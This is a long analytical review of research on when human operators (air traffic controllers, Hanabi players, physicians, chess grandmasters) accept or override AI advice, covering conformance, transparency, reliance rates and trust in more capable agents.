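The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced at Hanabi judged Other-Play more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful. Westin similarly thinks that conformance may matter only to experts, who have settled ways of working. In his follow-up studies, the trainees showed a small difference in the expected direction and the experienced controllers showed none. These results do not support his view, but the studies are too small to count heavily against it.

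The Hanabi experiment is a less clean test of conformance than MUFASA. SmartBot followed common human conventions, not the habits of its particular partner. The two agents also differed in many other ways, and the experiment included only one agent of each kind. Shared conventions also matter more in Hanabi than in accepting an advisory, because a hint is of little use if the partner misreads it, while a controller can use a plan to turn B without knowing how the agent chose it.

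The more recent *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people, each of whom played four games with one agent and four with another. This time, people rated some learned agents higher than the rule-based ones. Those learned agents had been trained by off-belief learning, which starts from play based only on the information in the game, without conventions. So people do not object to learned partners as such, and an agent does not have to copy human habits to be a welcome partner. The study included no agents trained to imitate people, because their developers had not released them, so it did not show whether people would have rated those even higher.

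The 2025 study also found that the score a person achieved with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it as a teammate. The correlation was 0.35, but it fell to 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded, so that the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Moves that looked clearly irrational seemed to matter a good deal. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded cards it knew it could play would lower its rating by 9 points out of 35. This is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one made this mistake on more than about half a per cent of moves. Players' complaints during the games also suggested that irrational moves mattered. Of the card plays that they marked as "questionable" by pressing a button, 43 per cent involved cards that the agent should have known it could not play.

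Such moves are usually bad, so people have good reason to dislike them. A good move that looks bad is a harder case. Siu and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol. Observers first took the move for a mistake and later saw it as decisive. Siu and colleagues suggest either training a cooperative agent not to make such moves or explaining them to its human partner in advance. Training the agent to avoid them would make it more acceptable, but it would give up some of its best moves.

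In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play and with a learned agent. The study was meant to help validate new questionnaires on how people perceive their partners. Including a human partner provides a useful baseline that the two studies by Siu and colleagues lacked.

### What acceptance does not show

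The MUFASA experiment could not measure whether controllers were right to accept or reject advisories, because every solution was safe and the team did not score the alternatives that controllers chose when they rejected an advisory. A controller who rejected a colleague's plan might have replaced it with a better or worse one. Controllers' higher acceptance of conformal advice therefore shows that they liked it more, but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

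The experiment also recorded agreement, response time and the difficulty of each scenario, but controllers were not asked how much they trusted the system. The results plausibly suggest that conformance builds trust, but the experiment did not test this directly.

If it does, Westin warns that such trust can grow regardless of how well the agent performs, which he considers an ethical question for designers. His idea of conforming at first and shifting to better strategies later relies on trust that controllers formed while the agent was proposing their own plans. That trust is poor evidence about the different plans that come later, because controllers have only seen that the agent can copy their plans, not that it can improve on them.

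Researchers could test for misuse by making ten of every hundred advisories unsafe, half of them in the controller's own style and half in a colleague's. If controllers caught fewer of the unsafe advisories in their own style, familiarity would be making them less careful. They might instead catch more, since people may know the weak points of their own methods. MUFASA's 75 per cent acceptance rate is compatible with either result.

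## Does transparency help operators accept a plan unlike their own?

MUFASA tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own solutions, but it compared displays only in a small follow-up with trainees. MAHALO varied both the match and the display, and tested them on working controllers. The MAHALO team expected transparency to help most when the agent's plan differed from the controller's. Westin and colleagues tested 34 controllers (Cocchioni and colleagues report 35) and analysed 32, excluding two whose data contained errors. The 18 Italians averaged 21 years of experience and the 14 Swedes 16.5, far more than MUFASA's participants.

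### How the MAHALO team made its advice

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with six traffic scenarios presented six times each. In every scenario, two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to meet. The same controllers later supervised an agent that did the routine work and issued an advisory when it found a conflict. This second session took place four weeks after the first in Sweden and six weeks after it in Italy.

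There were three kinds of advice. Personal advice was meant to reproduce the individual controller's habits, and group advice was meant to reproduce the habits of the controllers in the study as a whole. Optimised advice came from an algorithm that learned by trial and error, without using either set of habits. It learned how early to act and what separation distance to aim for, to keep the aircraft safely apart with as little detour as possible.

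The team had the most trouble with the personal advice. They had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, but one person provided too little data for it to learn reliably, so they built each personal model from patterns in the controller's six solutions to the same conflict. A few controllers did nearly the same thing every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left. If a controller had turned aircraft A four times and aircraft B twice, advice to turn A would best summarize that record but still contradict two of the six solutions.

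There was enough data to train the group models, but the Swedish model's training data also included the Italian data. Italian solutions made up 720 of its 1,296 examples, so the "group" advice that Swedish controllers received reflected Italian habits more than Swedish ones.

The optimised advice also differed between the countries, because the team gave the algorithm different options in each. In Italy the advice was to act early, turn an aircraft by about 15 degrees and aim for a separation of 6.6 miles in one scenario and 7.7 in the other. In Sweden it was to act later and aim for more than 10 miles, twice the minimum. The team therefore analysed the two sites separately, and a difference between their results is weak evidence of a difference between Italians and Swedes.

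Each advisory appeared on one of three displays:

- The simplest drew a line showing the proposed heading.
- The second added a diagram with red zones for conflicting headings.
- The fullest also had a text explanation, which included the separation distance that the agent was aiming for.

Every controller saw all nine combinations of three kinds of advice and three displays in each of two scenarios. The aircraft converged at 68 degrees in scenario A and 134 degrees in scenario B. Controllers could accept an advisory as given, "nudge" the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory outright, which let them move the other aircraft. The simulation then paused while controllers rated how far they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it.

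### Results in Italy and Sweden

No kind of advice came out on top everywhere.

| | Optimised target | Agreement ratings | What controllers usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy, scenario A** | 6.6 miles | Optimised advice rated above personal and group advice | Accepted optimised advice as given, nudged the other two |
| **Italy, scenario B** | 7.7 miles | No overall difference between the three | No significant difference |
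| **Sweden, scenario A** | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised advice rated above group advice | Accepted personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, nudged or reversed group advice |
| **Sweden, scenario B** | 10.5 miles | Personal and group advice rated above optimised advice | Accepted personal and group advice as given, often nudged or reversed optimised advice |

In Italy's scenario A, controllers changed the separation in the optimised advice by about half a mile on average, compared with about a mile and a half for the other two kinds. They also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice, and the difference was significant on the simplest display. The personal models therefore failed at their only purpose, which was to match the controller's own solution, and the optimised advice was the closest to conformal in that scenario.

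The Swedish results look more like MUFASA's, although personal advice only tied for the highest agreement, with optimised advice in scenario A and with group advice in scenario B. Personal advice did best in scenario A, where controllers tended to leave it alone and responded to it faster than to group advice (p = 0.003).

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps make an advisory system more acceptable. This seems to overstate the benefit of the personal models, given what happened in Italy. The results better support the narrower claim that controllers respond well to advice that resembles what they would do, whichever algorithm produces it.

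Transparency had no significant main effect, and the trend was towards lower acceptance with more transparency. In some cases acceptance and agreement were highest on the simplest display. The display clearly interacted with the kind of advice only in Italy's scenario B (p = 0.011), where agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. The fall for optimised advice contrasts with a table presented by Bonelli and colleagues, in which explaining an agent's strange plan is meant to improve its status from "stupid AI" to "peculiar AI".

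The experiment may understate the displays' effect. Each controller met the same conflict nine times, and presumably saw the same optimised solution on all three displays. A controller who had read the agent's target on the fullest display could remember it when the simplest one appeared later. The team varied the order of the runs, which spreads this problem evenly across the displays but doesn't remove it. Their test for acceptance, understanding and similarity also compared all nine combinations at once, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the display.

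### More detail can expose a disagreement

Westin and colleagues think the fuller displays lowered agreement by revealing the separation distance. A line on the screen shows which way an aircraft will turn, but the controller has to judge how much room the turn will leave. If the text gives the target separation as 6.6 miles, a controller who prefers 9 can see immediately that the plan leaves less room than they would.

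The team calculated how far each controller's average separation in the first session was from the optimised target. They then compared the half of the controllers closer to the target with the half farther from it.

Italy's scenario B gives the clearest result. With the fullest display, the median controller in the closer half kept the advised separation, while the median controller in the farther half changed it by 2.57 miles (p < 0.001). The closer half also accepted the advice more readily (p = 0.014).

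In Italy's scenario A, controllers whose preferences were farther from the target agreed with the optimised advice more than the others did when they had only the simplest display (p = 0.031). With the fullest display, they agreed less than the others, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.094). Some controllers may have liked the advice only when they couldn't see how tight it was.

Ratings of understanding also followed preference. On the fullest display in the same scenario, the closer half said they understood the optimised advice better (p = 0.031), although both halves saw the same text. People may say a plan is hard to understand when they mean they wouldn't have chosen it, which is a problem for any study that uses such ratings to measure transparency.

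Each comparison is between two groups of nine controllers in Italy or two groups of seven in Sweden. Seven measures on three displays in four scenarios make 84 possible tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. The team reports 11 significant results, ten of which favour the closer half. Six of the 11 come from the fullest display, which fits the proposed mechanism, but four come from the simplest, which fits it less well. The split is also crude, since in Italy's scenario B a controller 1.0 mile from the target counts as closer and one 1.1 miles away as farther. Westin and colleagues name Sweden's scenario B as an exception to the pattern that the farther half responded less well as detail increased. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is exploratory.

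It also matters that the text explained the agent's solution without comparing it to the controller's. In the right-angled example, an agent acting 30 miles before the crossing needs a turn of about 18 degrees for a 6.6-mile separation, and a controller who wants 9 miles needs about 25. A display that put the two solutions side by side would show the controller that the extra 2.4 miles requires about 7 more degrees of turn. MAHALO's display showed controllers that they and the agent disagreed, but not how their solutions compared. Westin and colleagues say the next step is for systems to explain why a proposed solution is better than the one the operator prefers.

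### Visual explanations in the ARTIMATION trials

ARTIMATION, another European project, added more elaborate explanations. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe a trial with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds, generated a solution to each conflict. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the algorithm's solution for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they would use themselves.

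The "black box" display showed only the solution. The "heat map" added green areas where each aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would meet another, based on all the paths the algorithm had tried. The "storyboard" showed the solution as a sequence of steps, along with a less efficient alternative and the last moment the controller could act.

Participants rated the black box as more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). This preference was clear in the experts' ratings, and all 11 experts said in the debriefing that they preferred the black box. The students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. The experts' main reason was that they could take in the black box and decide faster. Some participants also worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen.

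That "black box" display showed more than its name suggests, including the instructions in order and the minimum distance between the aircraft. In MAHALO, only the fullest display gave controllers the agent's target distance in text. So the ARTIMATION experts had already seen the figure that seems to have mattered most in MAHALO, and they turned down everything added to it.

The debriefings suggest why explanations may do little to win over experts. Experts tended to compare the algorithm's solution with their own and assume theirs was best until the algorithm's proved better. Students gave the two equal weight, and those who began to doubt themselves when the solutions differed were mostly students. One controller was reluctant to accept anyone else's solution because he might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong. A heat map would not address this worry, which is about what happens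 after he accepts the solution.

A later paper reports the opposite result, apparently from the same trial. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the heat map made participants more willing to use the system than the black box (p = 0.048). Its 11 experts and ten students match the earlier sample in age, sex and job, and willingness was measured by combining the same two questions, about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future. Neither paper explains the reversal. The p-value indicates that ratings of the two displays differed, but not which was higher. Cartocci and colleagues also report that the experts favoured the black box in interviews, which fits the earlier result better than their own. Until somebody reconciles the two papers, the ratings are poor evidence that heat maps increase acceptance.

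Cartocci and colleagues also recorded brain activity, and infer from it that the heat map reduced mental workload (p = 0.034). The effect was small, with the display accounting for about 1.6 per cent of the variation. Workload may have fallen because the heat map made the solution easier to evaluate, or because participants put less effort into evaluating it. Participants did not think the heat map would affect their performance at work (p = 0.620).

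### When do controllers want an explanation?

Both projects built explanations first and then asked controllers for their opinions. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, 2025) instead began by asking when controllers would want an explanation. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, for at least two hours each, about an imaginary agent that resolves a conflict during peak traffic by turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The controllers considered 11 situations, such as doubting the agent or having to justify a decision to a supervisor.

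All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own view, and seven saw no need for an explanation, as MAHALO's designers had assumed. If they disagreed with the agent, more would reject the advice than accept it, and only half wanted an explanation, although the designers had assumed that one would be welcome. One controller saw no need for an explanation after rejecting an advisory. Another thought an explanation could completely change the decision if the agent had noticed something the controller had missed.

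Explanations also did not resolve distrust. Five of the eight considered them unnecessary when they doubted the system, and one pointed out that a controller who distrusts an agent will distrust its explanations too.

Controllers most often wanted explanations for work done after the event. All eight wanted them for writing reports, and six for learning from the agent. But they ranked writing reports near the bottom in importance (median rank 9.25 out of 11) and checking that an advisory is safe at the top (1.5). With eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098). For live traffic, they suggested modest aids, such as a "Why?" button that shows a line of text or highlights the relevant aircraft.

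Interviews record only what people expect to do, but in *TAPAS*, a third European project, Spanish controllers used a working prototype for three days in a simulation of busy airspace around Madrid. The prototype listed each conflict, the predicted closest distance and a ranking of possible instructions, but didn't explain how the algorithm had chosen them. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that controllers who disagreed with a solution still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. Most said that more information wouldn't necessarily have changed their understanding, because they had so little time and could rely on their own experience.

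Valle and colleagues conclude that controllers need to trust the system more than they need explanations, and that trust comes from seeing it perform well. They found that staff who plan traffic flows a day ahead already rely on an algorithm called CASA to assign delays, and trust it although they can't see how it works. The same staff thought detailed explanations would be useful in training and certification.

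The *TAPAS* findings come from questionnaires, debriefings and observation, and Valle and colleagues give no acceptance rates. Willingness to go along with a plan one disagrees with could also be a bad sign. It is somewhat reassuring that when the team made the prototype malfunction in several runs, the controllers noticed and took over every time. But Valle and colleagues say they expected this from well-trained people, and controllers are probably more alert on the third day of a trial than after years of using the same tool.

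These studies suggest that the best time to explain an agent's strategy is before or after the shift. A controller who learned in training why the agent turns aircraft early would not need to read the explanation when a conflict is a few minutes away.

### Explanations that persuade too well

Outside air traffic control, explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, the opposite of their effect in MAHALO. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Measuring only acceptance would make the explanations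 look successful, even though they made people easier to mislead, as the visible formula did in the apartment price experiments.

Explanations made people more compliant in one setting and, if anything, less so in another, probably because both the explanations and the readers differed. An explanation of an answer to a test question supports that answer, and a reader who isn't sure of the right one has little basis for rejecting it. MAHALO's text gave experienced controllers a number, and they had a firm idea of what that number should be. If so, an explanation makes people more selective when it contains something they can check against a standard of their own, and more compliant when it is merely convincing. This remains a guess because the two experiments differ in many other ways, but it fits the finding that the experienced controllers in ARTIMATION were harder to persuade than the students.

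Research on ship navigation reports a more favourable result, but on a different question. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and describes it as an important prerequisite for safe supervision. Understanding what a system is doing is part of judging its plan, but a navigator can understand the system and still prefer a different course.

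### Can lower acceptance be a success?

The MAHALO project began with the implicit assumption that transparency fosters acceptance, according to its official CORDIS summary, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*. The summary concludes that transparency should instead "optimize" agreement, raising it when the algorithm is good and lowering it when the algorithm is bad. Chen and colleagues expect transparency to affect trust in much the same way.

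Westin and colleagues object that which plan is optimal depends partly on the controller's preferences. They would judge transparency by whether it helps the operator make an informed decision about the plan, even if the operator rejects it.

Under both positions, lower acceptance can be a success, and MAHALO provides a possible example. In Sweden's scenario B, the optimised agent aimed for a separation of 10.5 miles. On the fullest display, both halves of the controllers reduced it, by a median of 1.05 miles in the closer half and 3.24 in the farther half. The larger reduction would still leave more than 7 miles. In the right-angled example, with a turn 30 miles before the crossing, it would reduce the turn from about 29 degrees to 20. Unless something else in the traffic called for such a wide margin, these controllers improved a wasteful plan, yet their changes would count as a failure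 in an acceptance score. The fullest display doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the pattern was similar on the simpler displays.

The Italian case is harder to judge. The optimised targets there were tighter than most controllers' own, so controllers who changed the advice were probably adding distance that the rules did not require. By the algorithm's measure, they made a good plan worse. But a wider margin also protects against forecast errors and lets the controller watch the pair less closely. The algorithm's goals included neither benefit, so calling the changes disuse would require first deciding how much those benefits matter.

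A fall in acceptance is a success only if the plans operators reject are worse than what they do instead. MAHALO's evidence suggests that more detail made some controllers more selective, but they selected for plans close to their own preferred margin. An operator with bad habits would do the same, so this selectivity doesn't show that the rejected plans were worse.

Acceptance can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the display. According to CORDIS, every MAHALO advisory moved only one aircraft, while some controllers would rather have turned both slightly. Once an advisory appears, the controller judges the conflict in relation to it and may settle for a version of the agent's plan that they would never have come up with alone. The controller also has the extra task of comparing the agent's plan with their own.

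Westin and colleagues propose letting controllers set their own separation margin and having the agent optimise everything else within it. This would remove the disagreement that MAHALO's fullest display could only show. But a controller who insists on 10 miles could lose much of the optimisation's potential savings, so the display would still need to show how much the wider margin reduces them.

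## When operator and agent disagree, whose plan should be followed?

A controller who wants to turn aircraft A and receives an advisory to turn aircraft B seldom has time to find out which plan is better. But the disagreement is itself evidence, and its strength depends on how often each of them is right. Take a simplified case in which every conflict has two possible solutions and only one is right. The agent picks the right one 95 per cent of the time and the operator 90 per cent. Their errors are independent, so a conflict that misleads one of them is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. Over 1,000 conflicts, this would be the result:

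| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | 855 | 95 |
| **Agent wrong** | 45 | 5 |

They disagree in 140 conflicts, and the agent is right in 95 of those:

P(agent right | they disagree) = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 68%

An operator who knows nothing else about the conflict should therefore follow the agent. But the disagreement raises the chance that the agent is wrong from 5 to 32 per cent, which is a good reason to look again if there is time. When the two agree, their shared answer is wrong in only 5 of 860 conflicts.

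### Shared errors, private information and costs

In practice, errors are rarely independent. An agent trained on controllers' past solutions will probably repeat some of their mistakes, and faulty radar data can mislead both. Suppose that each is right as often as before, but they are wrong together in 40 conflicts instead of 5. They now disagree in 70, and the agent is right in 60 of those, or 86 per cent. The operator is also less useful as a check on the agent. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would now get 960 conflicts right, down from 995, while the agent alone gets 950. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since the shared answer is wrong about 4 per cent of the time instead of 0.6.

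Private information changes the answer because the 95 and 90 per cent are averages, and the operator may know something about a particular conflict that the agent doesn't. If a pilot has just reported a storm that isn't in the agent's data, the agent's usual accuracy no longer applies. If the agent is right only half the time in such conflicts, while the operator is still right 90 per cent of the time, the agent is right in 10 per cent of their disagreements.

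The operator's confidence matters in a similar way. An operator with no reason to doubt the agent should override it only when more than 95 per cent sure, because below that the agent is more likely to be right. This rule works only if the operator's confidence is accurate. An operator who feels 99 per cent sure, but is right only 90 per cent of the time when they feel that way, should still follow the agent.

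Finally, following the more probable plan is better only if both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. Suppose that accepting a wrong advisory would bring two aircraft too close together, while rejecting a right one would only lengthen a flight. If the first mistake is ten times as harmful, accepting the advisory has an expected harm of 0.32 × 10 = 3.2, against 0.68 × 1 = 0.68 for rejecting it. The operator should then reject the advisory even though it is probably right. With these accuracies, rejecting is better whenever wrongly accepting is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting. Nobody can do this calculation in an emergency, and some safety-critical systems fix in advance whose instruction has priority.

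### Two rates of appropriate reliance

An operator who always followed the agent would get 950 of the 1,000 conflicts right. To do better, the operator has to tell good advice from bad when the two disagree. Researchers can measure this by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice, and then letting them change their minds. They calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people abandon a wrong answer for right advice.
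- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep a right answer against wrong advice.

Both rates exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the agent or on their own judgment.

In the example, the number of conflicts the operator gets right is 855 + (95 × AI reliance) + (45 × self-reliance). An operator with 70 per cent on both rates gets 953 right, only three more than the agent would alone. With 60 per cent AI reliance and 80 per cent self-reliance, the total is 948, two fewer than the agent alone. Making up for a loss of ten percentage points in AI reliance takes a gain of about 21 points in self-reliance, because the operator can miss right advice in 95 conflicts but can catch wrong advice in only 45.

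It is hard to raise either AI reliance or self-reliance without lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations but lowered self-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people corrected wrong advice only about 40 per cent of the time, with or without an explanation.

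### Do pairs beat the better partner?

Most experiments on people working with AI suggest that people don't choose well enough between their own judgment and the AI's to outperform the better of the two. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23), where g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

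It mattered a great deal which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that those who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They give an example in which the same experimental design was applied to different tasks:

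| Task | AI alone | People alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| **Classifying images of birds** | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The disagreement calculation gives a rough estimate of how well these people chose. The estimate is based on the assumptions that errors were independent, that people kept any answer the AI agreed with, and that they never found the right answer when both they and the AI had started out wrong. On those assumptions, people chose correctly with the birds in about 86 per cent of the cases where exactly one partner was right. With the hotel reviews, they chose correctly in about 60 per cent of such cases, but would have been right in 69 per cent if they had followed the AI every time.

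Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone, which the second comparison requires. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. The main result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

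Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts how a particular control room would perform. Pairs tended to do better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison was exploratory. A pair that does worse than the AI alone may still be worth having, because legal, ethical or safety concerns can rule out full automation.

### Checking a plan

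Operator-agent pairs lose most when the agent is stronger, which is also when its plans are most useful. The operator then needs a reason to rely on a plan that he or she could not have made. The most direct way to get one is to check the plan, which is often easier than finding it. For example, an air traffic controller can confirm on the display that a heading keeps two aircraft apart without knowing whether another heading would save more fuel. This check can catch a dangerous plan, but not a safe one that wastes fuel.

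*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw what they believed was an AI system's recommendation, and could then revise their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, such as a drastic increase in the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

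The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The 92 per cent figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the recommendation.

The physicians could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, but this ability is less useful when unsafe advice is rare. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one in 20 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop between six and seven safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Stopping some of those safe recommendations might still be sensible, since a safe dose isn't necessarily the best one.

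The physicians seem to have judged the advice mostly by what they already thought. The team recorded the eye movements of 19 of them. These physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendations were unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations on it or go back to the patient's data. The nurse also tried to change each physician's mind about one of the unsafe recommendations. This nearly always failed, but two junior physicians who had meant to stop the recommendation allowed it.

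The researchers invented all the recommendations and designed the unsafe ones to look inappropriate to most clinicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports 93 per cent agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings in a pilot with other doctors. The experiment therefore shows that physicians can reject advice that departs badly from normal practice, but it doesn't show whether they would accept advice that departs from it because it is better. In what Festor and colleagues call the "mysterious oracle dilemma", an AI system that improves outcomes on average will sometimes give harmful advice, and doctors who don't know its reasons have to distinguish that advice from unusual advice that is better than normal practice.

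### Learning to recognise a better plan

Chess is a good place to study surprising plans that are better than the expert's own, because the best programs play at a superhuman level. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, such plans from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games.

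The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for directions in the program's internal activity that scored higher along the chosen line, and treated each one as a candidate concept. They then tested whether examples of the concept helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the right move in new positions. Finally, they kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

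The grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, though one went from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

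In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position enough for White to sacrifice its queen later. The grandmasters could appreciate such ideas once they saw them played out, and one called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot". They still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson.

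Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. Differences in puzzle difficulty could have affected the scores, and the first round may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group taught with ordinary AlphaZero games would have helped separate the two effects, as it did when the researchers taught the weaker version of the program. Still, the results suggest that operators can learn to recognise some of a stronger agent's plans, given examples and plenty of time to study them.

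Checking a plan fails when people can't recognise a good plan even after seeing it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. It compares these people to someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner. That person could follow every line of the drawing and still not see why the machine would cool a room, because they don't know the relevant physics.

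### Relying on a track record

An operator who can't check an agent's plan may still know that the agent has done well before. That track record is good evidence as long as the new case resembles the old ones. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found that new cases can differ from the old ones just when operators most want help. They used the records of 6,928 patients to estimate how well an AI system's treatment advice would have worked. Overall, the estimated results were better than those of the patients' doctors.

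The AI's advantage over the doctors disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, and it may have done worse than they did. Its advantage did not drop this way among patients who were simply more severely ill, so a doctor who trusted the system less for sicker patients would have been cautious in the wrong cases.

The team then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, with the AI's advice on all but one. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. With a single recommendation, they did so 56.3 per cent of the time. This gain could be due to chance (p = 0.077), but the physicians clearly did much better than if they had followed the recommendation every time, which would have led to an optimal treatment in only 31.8 per cent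 of cases.

Physicians did so partly by adapting the recommendation. The treatments formed a grid, with fluids on one axis and drugs to raise blood pressure on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it on the grid, and these nearby treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. But physicians adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was bad as when it was good. Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unwelcome recommendation made physicians reconsider the case, though only seven physicians said so themselves.

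Physicians who saw two or three options to consider did no better than unaided ones (47.9 per cent), and those who saw options to avoid did slightly worse (42.9 per cent). Several physicians found conflicting options frustrating.

### Confidence in the agent's goals

An operator can also rely on an agent without checking its plan or knowing its record on similar cases, if the operator is confident that the agent is competent and has the right goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*. When a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, he can predict that they will arrive there without being able to predict any of the turns.

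Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies this to agents more capable than the person judging them. The term means being less confident about what an agent will do but more confident about the result. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. If people could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, they could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its every move, but they could be confident that it would try to win and was good at it.

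People should interpret a surprising move according to how the program chose it. Arbital describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer has the same expectations of both programs, but an unlikely move by Deep Blue probably means it found something good that the observer missed, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably just bad.

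Most real agents lie between the two. Suppose a good plan looks bizarre to the operator 2 per cent of the time and a bad plan 40 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of an agent's plans are good, the ones that look bizarre are about as likely to be bad as good. If 99.9 per cent of its plans are good, about 98 per cent of the ones that look bizarre are good. An operator can therefore trust a bizarre-looking plan only if the agent is very reliable.

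Unpredictability doesn't prove that an agent is competent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an agent can surprise people by searching options they find hard to think about, and still be worse than they are at the task. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so a surprising move is either equally good or a mistake.

Trusting an agent's goals is also dangerous if the goals are wrong. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent because the program is so good at winning. An agent that minimises fuel burn and ignores a controller's need for a margin will pursue the wrong result just as skilfully. Operators can rarely verify an agent's goals themselves, so they depend on whoever approved the system. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that anyone approving the design of a more capable agent has to do so without knowing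 exactly what it will do.

### Should an agent always obey?

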